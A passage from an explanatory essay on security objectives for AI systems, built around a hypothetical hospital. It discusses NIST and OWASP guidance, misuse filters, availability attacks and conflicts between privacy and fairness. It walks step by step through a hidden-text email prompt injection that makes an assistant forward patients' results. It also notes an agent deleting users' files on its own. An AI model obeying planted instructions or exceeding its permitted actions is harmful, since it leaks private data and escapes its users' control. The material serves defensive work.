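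There are exceptions, though. Many colour photocopiers will not copy banknotes, banks monitor their customers for money laundering, and many companies that make DNA to order check whether a sequence belongs to a dangerous organism. A company that runs a model on its own computers is more like a bank than a pen manufacturer, because it handles every request and can close an account. The comparison doesn't work for a company that publishes its model's weights, because publishing them gives up that control.

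Narayanan and Kapoor's better argument is that a model often lacks the information to determine what a request is for. A scam email may have the same wording as a real message from a bank and differ only in its harmful link. The model has no access to the link's destination, but the recipient's email provider can check it. Computer security has the same problem. GAO reports that defenders use generative AI to find vulnerabilities in source code, and the same ability would be useful to attackers.

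This is a convincing argument against trying to block every harmful email at the model, but it is weaker for requests that have few innocent purposes, such as detailed help with making a nerve agent. The organisation that deploys a model may know much more than its developer. A hospital, for example, knows that a billing clerk has no reason to tell strangers they have won a lottery. It makes sense for the developer to block a short list of very dangerous uses for everyone, and for the hospital to add rules that fit its staff.

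### Safety or security?

Putting misuse under security can also make security harder to distinguish from safety. People often use "safety" for protecting the world from a system and "security" for protecting a system from attackers. Misuse involves an attacker, as in security, but the victim is outside the system, as in safety.

Xiangyu Qi and co-authors accept that safety and security overlap in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024). They argue that the two fields developed separately and use basic terms inconsistently, and that people who manage AI risks need both perspectives. Zhiqiang Lin, Huan Sun and Ness Shroff emphasize the boundary more in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025). They argue that using the two terms interchangeably causes confusion, and they propose separate definitions and research areas, although they agree that failures in one can cause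 failures in the other.

A company might mistakenly treat success at preventing misuse as evidence that its system and data are well protected, or the reverse. A chatbot that refuses every request for help making a weapon may still leak its users' messages, and a chatbot running on a well-guarded server may still help anyone with any request.

NIST has not settled whether misuse belongs under security either. Its taxonomy of attacks includes misuse, but its workshop slides, *AI Incident Management*, put misuse and attacks on AI in separate workstreams. The one for attacks updates cybersecurity practice, and the other covers misuse together with malfunctions, with a focus on harm to national security and public safety.

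That division is reasonable, because the two kinds of incident need different responses. The hospital repairs its own system after a break-in. The clerk's scam leaves it nothing to repair, but it has to preserve the logs, close the account and find the pensioners. Preventing misuse can still be a security objective if security staff do the first part of this work and the hospital decides in advance who does the rest.

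### What do NIST and the AI companies ask for?

NIST's guidance on misuse sets seven objectives for companies: identify possible misuse, plan how to manage it, protect the model from unauthorised access, measure the risk, reduce it before release, monitor and respond to misuse afterwards, and disclose what they do. Only the third, protecting the model from unauthorised access, is a classical security goal.

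The guidance is voluntary, and NIST still listed it as a draft on 2 March 2026. The second public draft, dated January 2025, takes its definition of a dual-use foundation model from an executive order that President Trump revoked that same month, which may help to explain the delay in finalising it.

Its most useful tool for a smaller organisation is the threat profile, which has four parts. The clerk's scam is too minor for the draft's scope, but the format still works:

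- **Who might misuse the model:** a clerk with a staff account.
- **The chain of tasks needed to do harm:** find addresses, write the emails, collect the money and hide it.
- **Where the model helps:** only with writing the emails.
- **The harm:** pensioners lose their savings.

The profile shows that the model helps with one task in four, so the hospital could also disrupt the others, for example by stopping staff from exporting lists of addresses.

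The draft covers only marginal risk, meaning the risk that a model adds to what people could already do with other tools. A simple way to write this is:

marginal risk = (chance of harm with the model − chance of harm without it) × size of the harm

Suppose the chance of a successful scam in a year is 4 per cent without the assistant and 6 per cent with it, and a scam would cost its victims £100,000. The marginal risk is 2 per cent of £100,000, or £2,000 a year. Someone who ignored the 4 per cent baseline would attribute £6,000 a year to the assistant. But the baseline is hard to estimate, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to set it high.

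NIST has also begun to plan for misuse that safeguards fail to prevent. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May 2026 workshop. The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Future work includes clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. This matters especially for misuse, because the company that notices it may have no relationship with the victim.

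A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *NIST揭AI資安應變缺口 監控與鑑識面臨挑戰* (2026), adds that investigators may struggle to reproduce an incident because an AI system can behave differently under similar conditions. If an attacker takes over an agent with access to many tools, isolating one computer may not contain the damage. The participants recommended closer monitoring of models as they run, a common format for reporting incidents, and practice exercises.

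The largest AI companies have their own frameworks, which they revise often. In the 2025 versions, none of three leading companies promised to prevent all misuse:

- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm once a model passed a threshold for, say, biological or cyber capabilities.
- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set misuse thresholds for weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation.
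- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy asked whether the safeguards on a sufficiently dangerous model would withstand persistent attempts at misuse.

All three companies dealt with weight theft under separate security measures. In these documents, "security" therefore mostly meant protecting the model, and misuse came under deployment safeguards. The frameworks also focused on catastrophes, so a small fraud like the clerk's would fall under a company's ordinary usage rules.

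### Why can nobody promise to prevent misuse?

NIST's draft states that its practices can't guarantee that nobody will misuse a model, and that current safeguards are often brittle. Better engineering will help, but mathematical results, including two cited by Vassilev and colleagues, suggest that some of the problem will remain.

One reason is that no model-based detector can stop every forbidden output, as David Glukhov and co-authors argue in *LLM Censorship* (2023). Part of their argument relies on a classic result about computer programs. Suppose a perfect checker could tell whether any program would ever do harm. If a harmful command is added to the end of a harmless program, the new program does harm only if the original part finishes running, so the checker could also tell whether any harmless program finishes. Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no method can do this for every program,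 so the perfect checker can't exist.

The other comes from *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), by Yotam Wolf and co-authors. If a model has any chance at all of behaving in some unwanted way, then under their assumptions some prompt exists that will bring the behaviour out. They treat the model as a mixture of a well-behaved part, G, and a badly behaved part, B, whose share of the mixture is α. After the model reads a text s, the odds that B is producing the answer are:

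odds = α/(1 − α) × B(s)/G(s)

Here B(s) and G(s) are the probabilities that each part would have produced s. Suppose α is one in a million, and B is twice as likely as G to produce each sentence of s. Each sentence then doubles the odds that s came from B. After 20 sentences the odds have grown about a million times (2²⁰), and s is equally likely to have come from either part. If further training makes α a million times smaller, reaching even odds takes about 40 sentences instead of 20. Making bad behaviour much rarer on average therefore gives surprisingly little protection against the worst prompt.

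The theorem proves that such a prompt exists, not that anyone can find it. It also doesn't apply if α is exactly zero, or if the two parts are too similar to distinguish with any text.

NIST (2026) announced another proof in June 2026, which extends Kurt Gödel's logic to AI. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. NIST says the proof supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems.

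A proof that no defence is perfect does not show how often a good one fails. Vassilev (2025), in the slides *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, therefore overstates the case by describing impossibility results as "making security intractable". Fred Cohen proved in the 1980s that no program can detect every computer virus without error, and antivirus software is still worth having. The 2025 taxonomy, which Vassilev co-authored, makes the more careful claim that testing before release can still close off many attacks and make the rest not worth the effort for many attackers.

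### What does a good filter do with ten million requests?

Even a very accurate filter has trouble with misuse, because misuse is rare. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, 100 of them malicious. Its filter catches 99 per cent of malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of innocent ones.

| | Requests | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| Innocent | 9,999,900 | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 |

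The filter flags about 10,100 requests, and fewer than 1 per cent of them are malicious. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 100,000 for half of the flags to be right.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what the service does after a flag. If it only declines to answer, one innocent request in a thousand fails, which most customers would tolerate. If it closes the account or calls the police, it wrongs about 100 people for every malicious request it catches. Staff could read every flagged request, but at five minutes each, that would take about 840 hours.

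The service can do much better by counting flags per account. Suppose the innocent requests come from a million customers who send ten each, the malicious ones come from five accounts that send 20 each, and the service reviews any account with at least three flags. If false alarms are independent, the chance that an innocent customer gets three or more is about 120 × 0.001³, or roughly one in eight million. The service would probably review all five malicious accounts and no innocent ones.

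In practice, however, false alarms aren't independent. A researcher who studies poisons would set off the filter repeatedly, so the service needs a way to approve such customers. It also has to keep records of what people ask, which reduces their privacy.

Limiting repeated attempts is also important. If each malicious request has a 1 per cent chance of getting past the filter, independently of the others, an attacker who can make 100 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If the service suspends the account after three flags, the chance falls to about 3 per cent. The 3 per cent figure is optimistic, because a persistent attacker may open new accounts and will learn from each failure.

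### An objective the hospital can test

The hospital could replace "prevent system from misuse" with this:

*Three testers with ordinary staff accounts and a week to try must not get the assistant to complete any of the 60 tasks on our list of forbidden uses. The assistant may refuse at most one in 1,000 ordinary requests. Security staff must review any account within one working day of its third flag.*

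The limit on refusals is necessary because an assistant that refused everything would pass the rest of the test. Reviews have a deadline because some misuse will get through. All the numbers are illustrative.

If the testers fail at all 60 tasks, the hospital can't conclude that the true success rate is zero. If the tasks were a random sample, the upper end of the usual 95 per cent range would be about 5 per cent. But the hospital chose the tasks, and a real attacker may think of something else, so that figure is only a rough guide.

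The testers also have less time than a determined member of staff. NIST recommends making up for such gaps by giving testers extra resources or an easier version of the task. For instance, the hospital could tell them how the restrictions work. It should repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the restrictions, because the earlier result applied to a different system.

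## What do the five objectives leave out?

Xiong and colleagues present the five objectives as protecting every asset they identified. A team can check this by drawing a table with assets as rows and properties as columns. Cells marked "Listed" are combinations that one of the objectives names. The other cells give examples of what could go wrong in the hospital.

| Asset | Authenticity | Integrity | Confidentiality | Availability |
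|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Listed | Listed | Listed | Criminals encrypt the scan archive |
| Feature vectors | An impostor program supplies the numbers | Listed | Listed | The extraction program crashes |
| Learning algorithm and settings | Staff install a fake software library | An intruder changes a training setting | A competitor copies the method | The settings are lost, so nobody can retrain |
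| Trained model | A downloaded model has a false publisher's name | Listed | Listed | An intruder deletes the model |
| Prediction inputs | A scan has the wrong patient's name | Someone doctors a scan | A visitor reads a new scan | Scans do not reach the model |
| Prediction outputs | Someone forges a result | "Tumour" becomes "no tumour" on its way to the doctor | An employer sees a diagnosis | The result arrives after the operation |

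The objectives cover seven of the 24 combinations. The availability column is empty, although Xiong and colleagues include availability in their definition of robustness. The rows for the learning algorithm, the inputs and the outputs are empty too.

A broader reading of the objectives could fill a few more cells. If "integrity of trained model" includes the model's behaviour, it covers a scan that someone has altered so that the model gives a wrong answer. It still doesn't cover a correct answer that someone changes before the doctor sees it, because the model itself worked correctly.

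The owner of Husky AI could ignore most of the gaps in the table, since little depends on whether a picture shows a husky. The table also covers only the classical objectives. Bias and misuse concern what a system does to people and don't belong to any one asset, so a full table could still omit a serious harm.

### Attacks on availability

An attacker can make a model useless by ruining its accuracy, overwhelming its users with false alarms, or making it too slow or expensive to run.

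Poisoning can ruin a model's accuracy on inputs in general. Vassilev and colleagues treat this separately from backdoors and from poisoning aimed at particular inputs. Suppose a model gives each new scan the label of the most similar training scan, and is always right when the training labels are intact. If an attacker flips a fifth of those labels at random, the model will be wrong about a fifth of the time. A model that takes a majority vote among the five most similar scans would be wrong only about 6 per cent of the time, because it errs only when at least three of the five labels are false. A capable attacker would therefore choose which labels to flip rather than flip them at random.

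Once an accuracy test reveals the damage, the hospital needs a working model to return to, so an availability objective should include a time limit for recovery.

False alarms are easier to overlook. Xiong and colleagues use an older classification by Barreno and co-authors, in which missed attacks violate integrity and too many false alarms violate availability. In their example, a network intrusion detector flags so much legitimate traffic that staff either start ignoring the alerts or have to stop normal work.

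Suppose the hospital's model checks 1,000 scans a day, 20 of which show tumours, and doctors have time to review 80 flagged scans. An attacker raises the false-alarm rate by getting healthy scans labelled as tumours in the training data.

| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Tumours flagged | 20 | 20 |
| Healthy scans flagged | 49 (5%) | 294 (30%) |
| All flagged scans | 69 | 314 |
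| Tumours the doctors reach that day | 20 | About 5 |

The last figure assumes that doctors review flagged scans in random order. The model still finds every tumour, so it would pass the test for missed tumours proposed earlier, but most patients with tumours have to wait. To stay within 80 reviews, the hospital can tolerate a false-alarm rate of about 6 per cent, and it should also test whether the model stays within that limit under attack.

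The third kind of attack increases the computing resources needed for each answer. In *Sponge Examples* (2020), Ilia Shumailov and co-authors designed inputs that increased the energy some vision and language models used by a factor of 10 to 200. An attacker can often get a similar effect with a language model by asking for very long answers, since the model generates them one token at a time.

OWASP calls the broader problem unbounded consumption in its list of risks for language-model applications. Coker (2026) writes in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that the category includes disrupting a service, running up its owner's bill and cloning the model. OWASP recommends quotas on the number of requests from each source. These quotas should also count tokens. If an ordinary request uses 500 tokens and a malicious one uses 50,000, then 100 malicious requests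 use as many tokens as 10,000 ordinary ones.

The hospital's missing availability objective could be:

*On a clinic day, 99 per cent of results must reach the doctor within ten minutes, and the model must flag at most 6 per cent of healthy scans. Both limits must hold while an attacker uses one account's full quota. If the model fails, staff must be able to restore the previous version within four hours.*

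### How can an email hijack an assistant?

The gaps matter more when a model can act. Suppose the hospital lets its language-model assistant read, search and send email on behalf of staff. An attack could go like this:

1. An attacker emails a doctor. White text on the white background contains an instruction to find messages about test results and forward them to an outside address.
2. The doctor asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail.
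3. The software puts the doctor's request and the emails into one prompt, where the white text looks like any other text.
4. The model follows the hidden instruction and uses its email tools to search and forward.
5. The mail server accepts the commands because they come from the doctor's account.

This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker puts instructions in content that the model will read. It resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form on a website. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. *Understand How AI Systems Can Be Attacked, and Defend Them* (Cheah, 2026) argues that prompt injection is unlikely to have a complete fix, because it exploits the ability to follow natural language that makes the model useful.

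In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which one email could make the assistant leak its user's data without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers.

The attacker can choose which property to violate by changing the hidden text:

| Hidden instruction | Property violated |
|---|---|
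| Forward messages about test results | Confidentiality |
| Say in the summary that a supplier has new bank details | Integrity |
| Leave every other message out of the summary | Availability |

One email could contain all three instructions. The index in Vassilev and colleagues' 2025 taxonomy lists prompt injection in general under all four attacker goals, but indirect prompt injection only under availability, integrity and privacy. The fourth goal, misuse, is probably missing because the user is the victim of an indirect injection and has not tried to break any rules.

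### What is the assistant allowed to do?

The index has no main category for authorisation. It lists "compromising connected resources" under privacy, a label that poorly describes an agent deleting files or paying a false invoice.

In the email attack, every ordinary permission check succeeds because the doctor is allowed to read and forward the messages, and the assistant is allowed to act for the doctor. But the doctor asked only for a summary. Security engineers call such an assistant a confused deputy, Norm Hardy's 1988 term for a program tricked into misusing its legitimate authority.

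OWASP's name for the underlying weakness is excessive agency. Coker lists three causes, which the email assistant illustrates:

- **Excessive functionality:** it has a tool for sending messages, though the doctor uses it only for summaries.
- **Excessive permissions:** it can search ten years of mail to summarise one morning's.
- **Excessive autonomy:** it can send a message before the doctor has seen it.

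An AI assistant can cause harm without an attacker. Cheah mentions concerns about OpenClaw, an AI agent, deleting users' files on its own. An objective about what the assistant may do covers harmful actions whether or not an attacker causes them.

Steve Wilson, who co-led the OWASP list and works for the security company Exabeam, recommends four controls: read-only tools, requests made with the user's own limited permissions, a checkpoint that enforces policy between the model and other systems, and human approval for actions that are hard to reverse (Constantin, 2026, *The hardest AI security problems*).

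Limiting the assistant to the doctor's own permissions protects other people's mailboxes but not the doctor's, since the doctor is allowed to forward mail. Removing the sending tool stops the forwarding, but a "read-only" web browser can still leak data if the assistant puts private text in the address of a page it requests. Human approval can stop the attack, unless the assistant asks so often that doctors approve requests without reading them.

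The checkpoint is probably the most useful of the four. It can be an ordinary program with a simple rule, such as refusing to contact any new outside address until the doctor approves it. Hidden instructions that fool the model can't change this rule. The checkpoint has to cover every route out, including web requests, and it can't stop a false sentence in a summary.

### Who sent the message?

Non-repudiation means being able to prove who did what. After the attack, the mail server's log shows that the doctor's account forwarded the test results. The doctor denies it, and no one can tell from the log whether the doctor ordered the forwarding, the model made a mistake, or an outsider planted an instruction.

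A more useful log would record:

- the doctor's original request
- every text in the prompt and where it came from
- the version of the model
- every tool the model used, with the exact command
- any approval, and who gave it

The hospital should store the log where the assistant cannot alter it. Otherwise, a hidden instruction could tell the assistant to delete the evidence.

Even this log records only what the model read, but investigators also need to know which text caused the action. They can run the same request many times in a sealed copy of the system, with and without the suspicious email. If the assistant forwards the results in 18 of 20 runs with the email and in none of the 20 runs without it, the email is almost certainly the cause. One run of each would be weak evidence, because a language model can respond differently to the same prompt.

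Standards for such records are still developing. After its May 2026 workshop on incidents, NIST named monitoring and evidence collection as areas for future work. OWASP has taken over the Agent Control Standard, which requires agents to be "inspectable, traceable and instrumentable", according to OWASP's *Resources Library*. OWASP (2026) expects the standard to extend its advice to controls that work while an agent is running.

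For the email assistant, the hospital could add two objectives:

*The assistant must not send anything outside the hospital unless the user has approved the content and the recipient.*

*For every action the assistant takes, the hospital must be able to show whose request started it, what the model had read and who approved it.*

Testing the model alone is a risky way to judge the first objective. Suppose testers plant hidden instructions in 300 emails and none succeeds. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate still extends to about 1 per cent. At that rate, an attacker who sent 500 such emails would almost certainly succeed at least once. The hospital should therefore enforce the rule in the mail software and test whether anything can get around it.

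### NIST's draft on agents

The section on agent security in the 2025 edition of the NIST taxonomy is less than a page long. According to NIST's announcement, the November 2026 draft, SP 2400-102, focuses on agents and adds a separate index of attacks on them.

A separate index is a sensible change because a team building an agent has to consider its tools and permissions as well as its model. It should also help teams that work from a list of attacks find threats that are missing from a pipeline ending in a prediction. But a team still has to look elsewhere for accidents, such as an agent deleting the wrong files.

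The draft's use of "SI", for super intelligence, is part of a wider change in NIST's wording. NIST was still writing "AI" on 9 June 2026, when it announced its proof about monitoring. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) is a general topic page that now has the new name. It was last changed on 30 September 2026, and the description of its main picture still refers to "different areas of AI". The keywords for Vassilev and colleagues' draft still include "artificial intelligence" and "chatbot". Anyone looking for NIST's guidance should search for both terms.

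### The 2026 OWASP list

OWASP published its latest list of the ten main risks for language-model applications in August 2026. The order below comes from SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, and the last column is a judgement about the five objectives.

| Rank | Risk | Do the five objectives cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Partly, through model integrity and misuse |
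| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Partly: training data, but not users' messages |
| 3 | Excessive agency | No |
| 4 | Supply chain risks | Partly: outside data, but not the origin of models or software |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Yes |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | No |
| 7 | Misinformation | No |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | No |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Yes |
| 10 | Improper output handling | No |

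Hidden context is text, such as standing instructions, that the software gives the model without showing the user. Improper output handling means passing a model's answer to another program without checking it, which is dangerous if the answer contains a command. Both involve the inputs and outputs that have no objective of their own. A very broad reading of model integrity could also cover misinformation.

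Constantin reports that practitioners' views counted for three quarters of the ranking and a set of 6,639 recorded incidents for the rest. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, and unbounded consumption from tenth to sixth.

Prompt injection stayed first in OWASP's top ten, though it would not have made the list on incidents alone. Coker quotes OWASP's explanation that teams fight it hard, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database". That is plausible, but the count would also be low if practitioners were overestimating the risk. The count may also depend on how people record incidents. If a hidden instruction causes the doctor's mail to leak, an investigator who never finds the instruction will record only a leak.

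The exact ranks therefore deserve little weight. The list is more useful as a check for missing objectives, and five of its ten entries have no corresponding objective among the original five.

### Is a short list good enough?

Xiong and colleagues could reasonably reply that they wrote the list for a generic system and expected engineers to adapt it. They also say that a fuller threat model should include things such as open-source models and datasets that someone has tampered with. A short list is easier to remember, and Husky AI shows that even five objectives can be too many for a small system.

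The reply works well for authorisation and non-repudiation, because the pipeline ends with a prediction and a model that only returns a probability has no tools to misuse. A team that gives its model an email account has built a different kind of system and will probably need to add objectives.

A generic list should contain what nearly every system needs. The argument that gaps are specific to particular cases therefore works less well for availability, because almost every system has to be available to be useful. It also works less well for prediction inputs and outputs, which every model has.

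Teams can extend the list by adding security properties instead of an objective for every known attack, because properties are fewer and stay relevant longer. OWASP's guide to how its lists relate to other frameworks covers 51 vulnerabilities, too many for most teams to turn into separate objectives. STRIDE has included availability, authorisation and non-repudiation since 1999, so a team that checked the five objectives against it would have found all three missing.

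Cheah doubts that older methods are sufficient, because STRIDE assumes software that behaves predictably, while a language model's answers vary. This is a good reason to change how teams test an objective, for example by setting a maximum failure rate, but a weaker reason to replace the properties, since forwarding a patient's results to a stranger breaches confidentiality even if the model does it only once in a thousand times.

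The reply also assumes that teams will do the extra work. A team that wants a ready-made template, like the developers in Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues' study, might well copy the five objectives unchanged without noticing that availability is missing.

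## Which objectives conflict, and how strongly?

A team may be unable to meet all of its security objectives, because a defence that serves one can undermine another. Any effective monitoring for misuse will conflict to some degree with users' privacy. Most other conflicts that researchers have measured depend heavily on the training method and the amount of data, so a team can often reduce them.

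### How one defence affects another objective

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*, surveyed research on these side effects. They suspect that most of them come from overfitting and memorisation. A model overfits when it does much better on its training data than on new data. It memorises a record when it gets that record right only because it trained on it:

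memorisation of a record = Pr(right answer | trained with the record) − Pr(right answer | trained without it)

Suppose the hospital trains many versions of its tumour model. Of the versions trained with an unusual scan, 95 per cent classify it correctly, compared with 40 per cent of those trained without it. The scan's memorisation is the difference, 0.55. For a typical scan, the two figures might be 97 and 96 per cent, and the memorisation 0.01.

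Duddu and colleagues predict a defence's side effects by asking what it changes in the model and which attacks exploit that change. Adversarial training widens the difference between how a model treats its training records and how it treats other records. Membership inference relies on that difference, so adversarial training should make the attack more effective. Differential privacy shrinks the difference and should hinder the attack. Some defences make several changes that have opposing effects on an attack, and the prediction then depends on expert judgement.

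These predictions matched most of the published results in the survey, but this is weak support because the method came from the same literature. Two predictions about untested combinations also held up in experiments, which is stronger evidence. One was that training a model to be fair would make it harder to reconstruct a confidential input from the model's output.

Some objectives conflict only because of the technique chosen. For example, an owner can watermark a model by planting odd training examples and later checking whether a suspected copy has learned them. The model memorises these examples much as it would memorise a backdoor. A filter that removes odd examples could therefore also remove the watermark. The owner could avoid this conflict by comparing the two models' internal activity instead, which requires no planted data.

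A conflict is inherent if it follows from what the objectives mean, whatever technique the team uses. If two techniques meet an objective equally well but only one harms a second objective, the conflict comes from that technique.

### Robust models can reveal their training data

In adversarial training, a model learns only from altered versions of its training images, and the resistance it gains to such alterations often generalises poorly to new images. To find out whether an image was in the training data, an attacker can therefore alter it and check whether the model still classifies it correctly.

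In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) measured this on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes such as cats and cars. They trained a large neural network with and without adversarial training, which allowed changes of up to 8/255 (about 0.03) per pixel.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
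| Accuracy on new images | 95.0% | 87.3% |
| Accuracy on altered training images | 0% | 96.1% |
| Accuracy on altered new images | 0% | 46.6% |
| Accuracy of the best membership inference attack | 57.4% | 75.7% |

Guessing would give an attack accuracy of 50 per cent. A very simple rule explains almost all of the increase: the attacker answers "it was in the training data" whenever the model still classifies the altered image correctly. This answer is right for 96.1 per cent of the training images, and the rule correctly excludes 53.4 per cent of the others, which gives an average accuracy of 74.7 per cent.

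This rule is bad at identifying one patient with confidence, because it wrongly flags almost half of the new images. A negative answer is more informative, because the rule missed only 4 per cent of the training images. If it doesn't flag an image, that is good evidence that the image was not used in training. Song and colleagues chose the attacker's thresholds to maximise accuracy, so their figures are close to a worst case.

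Models that are about equally robust can leak different amounts. Another form of adversarial training classified 46.5 per cent of the altered new images correctly, about the same as the version in the table, but the best attack on it was only 67.1 per cent accurate. The main difference was that it fitted the altered training images less closely, classifying 76.1 per cent of them correctly, compared with 96.1 per cent for the version in the table. Duddu and colleagues also cite a proof that more training data reduces the leak. A hospital that wants a robust model should therefore compare several training methods and measure the leakage from each.

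In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) present a software library for testing how defences affect other risks. They used it to check whether adversarial training also helps an attacker infer a person's race or sex. On census records, the attacker's accuracy rose by only about two percentage points for each. On a set of face photographs, accuracy for race rose from 67 to 72 per cent at one setting, but results varied so much between runs that the rise could be due to chance.

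The researchers also tried to copy adversarially trained models through queries. As the adversarial training became stronger, the copies agreed with the originals more often, with agreement on the face photographs rising from 88 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. But the originals also became less accurate, so the attacker got a closer copy of a worse model. It would be premature to conclude that adversarial training makes a model easier to steal.

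### Private training can cost small groups more accuracy

At each step of differentially private training, the program calculates a gradient for each example, which is the change that the example would make to the parameters. It shortens any gradient above a set length (clipping), then adds random noise to their sum.

Clipping affects unusual examples most, because the model fits them badly, which makes their gradients long. With a maximum length of 1, a gradient of length 3 loses two thirds of its effect and one of length 12 loses eleven twelfths. Noise is also a bigger problem for a small group, because fewer examples move the model toward fitting that group.

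Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov showed this with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019). They cut the number of training images of 8s from 5,851 to 500, so that a batch of 256 images had only two or three of them. They then compared accuracy on 8s with accuracy on 2s, which were still common.

| Training | Accuracy on 2 | Accuracy on 8 |
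|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 97% |
| Differentially private (ε = 6.23) | 98% | 77% |

Clipping without noise gave 93 per cent on 8, so clipping alone caused only a small part of the loss. Group size didn't explain everything either. In a separate test on wildlife photographs, the private model did well on reptiles despite relatively few pictures of them.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found a similar gap when models classified tweets as positive or negative. They used 60,000 tweets in standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English, and private training reduced accuracy much more on the African-American English tweets. However, to make the task easier, they had tagged about 90 per cent of the tweets with an emoji that revealed the sentiment and dialect, so the experiment is a poor guide to how large the gap would be on real tweets.

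Part of this conflict is inherent. Suppose three patients have a rare type of tumour, and a model trained without their scans has a 10 per cent chance of recognising it. If the model must satisfy differential privacy with ε = 0.1 for each patient, no training method can use their scans to raise this chance above 10% × e^0.3, or 13.5 per cent. A larger increase would reveal more about the three patients than this guarantee allows.

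With 500 images and an ε of 6.23, the same calculation gives no useful limit. The fall from 97 to 77 per cent must therefore have come from the training method. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) proposes a method meant to prevent such unequal losses.

In *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026) trained random forests (which combine the answers of many decision trees) with and without differential privacy. One dataset records a bank's marketing results, with each customer's outcome labelled "favourable" or "unfavourable" to measure fairness. Most customers were at least 25 and had the unfavourable outcome.

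| Customers | Change in accuracy with private training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Under 25, unfavourable outcome | +4.1 |
| 25 or over, unfavourable outcome | +1.6 |
| Under 25, favourable outcome | −39.7 |
| 25 or over, favourable outcome | −35.0 |

Both age groups lost about the same amount, and nearly all the damage was to customers with the rarer outcome. The private model seems to have learned to give the common answer more often. In the hospital, where tumours are rare, a private model might miss more of them in both sexes.

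A test that only compared groups could easily fail to detect this. Suleymanov and colleagues found that most fairness scores improved under differential privacy, often because accuracy fell for every group and the gaps between groups narrowed. This is another reason for the hospital to limit the miss rate itself as well as the difference between men and women.

### Fairness rules can expose the people they protect

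If a small group is hard to learn, a model may satisfy a fairness constraint by memorising that group's training records, which then become easier to identify as training data.

Chang and Shokri tested this in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), using decision trees trained on records of law students. A decision tree classifies a record by applying a series of tests to it, and the tree's depth is the largest number of tests it can apply. A deeper tree can memorise more. The table shows how accurately an attacker could tell whether a student in the subgroup with the lowest accuracy was in the training data.

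| Maximum depth | Attack accuracy without a fairness constraint | Attack accuracy with one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56.1% | 58.3% |
| 10 | 71.1% | 81.8% |
| 15 | 87.4% | 95.5% |

At a depth of 10, the constraint raised the model's accuracy on the subgroup's training records from 43.4 to 54.3 per cent, but on new records only from 10.8 to 11.8 per cent. The students in this subgroup lost a lot of privacy and got almost no benefit from the constraint.

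The subgroup, which made up 2.7 per cent of the data, consisted of students in the larger racial group who had the less common outcome. A hospital that checked only for leakage about ethnic minorities could miss a similar problem.

Chang and Shokri also tried a technique that makes a trained model's answers fairer without retraining it. On artificial data, this reduced the attack's accuracy on the worst-off subgroup from 63.9 to 55 per cent. But it equalised the error rates mainly by lowering the model's accuracy on another subgroup from 84.7 to 47.9 per cent. Few hospitals would accept that loss of accuracy, even with the extra privacy.

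Suleymanov and colleagues later compared five fairness techniques on ten versions of six real datasets and one artificial dataset. No technique consistently raised or lowered the risk of membership inference across all models and datasets. One that enforces fairness during training, much like the one in the law-student experiment, reduced the risk in random forests but did poorly on single decision trees and neural networks. Giving more weight to under-represented records usually reduced the risk slightly. The conflict between fairness and confidentiality therefore depends mostly on the technique.

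The smallest groups were still the most exposed under every technique. Suleymanov and colleagues offer a simplified explanation in which one record's influence is roughly proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of training records in its group. A patient in a group of 50 would have about 100 times as much influence as one in a group of 5,000. This is only a rough guide because it assumes that the model learns about each group mainly from that group's own records.

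The fairness techniques changed overall accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points, but they changed accuracy for some subgroups by up to 33 points.

### Can a model be both private and perfectly fair?

In *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness*, Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019) argued that differential privacy can rule out exact fairness, even for a learner with unlimited data. In *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, Agarwal found a mistake in their argument that only constant models can satisfy both requirements. The model they had constructed as an unfair example was fair. Agarwal then proved a stronger version of the result.

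Suppose the hospital's training process satisfies differential privacy in its pure form, without the small extra term δ. Suppose also that the process must always produce a model that is fair on whatever data it receives. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Take any model h that the process could produce from some dataset. If one record changes, differential privacy lets the probability of h fall by a factor of at most e^ε. The probability was above zero, so it stays above zero.
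2. Change one record after another until the dataset has become any other dataset. The model h may now be extremely unlikely, but it is still possible.
3. The process must always produce a fair model, so h must be fair on every dataset.
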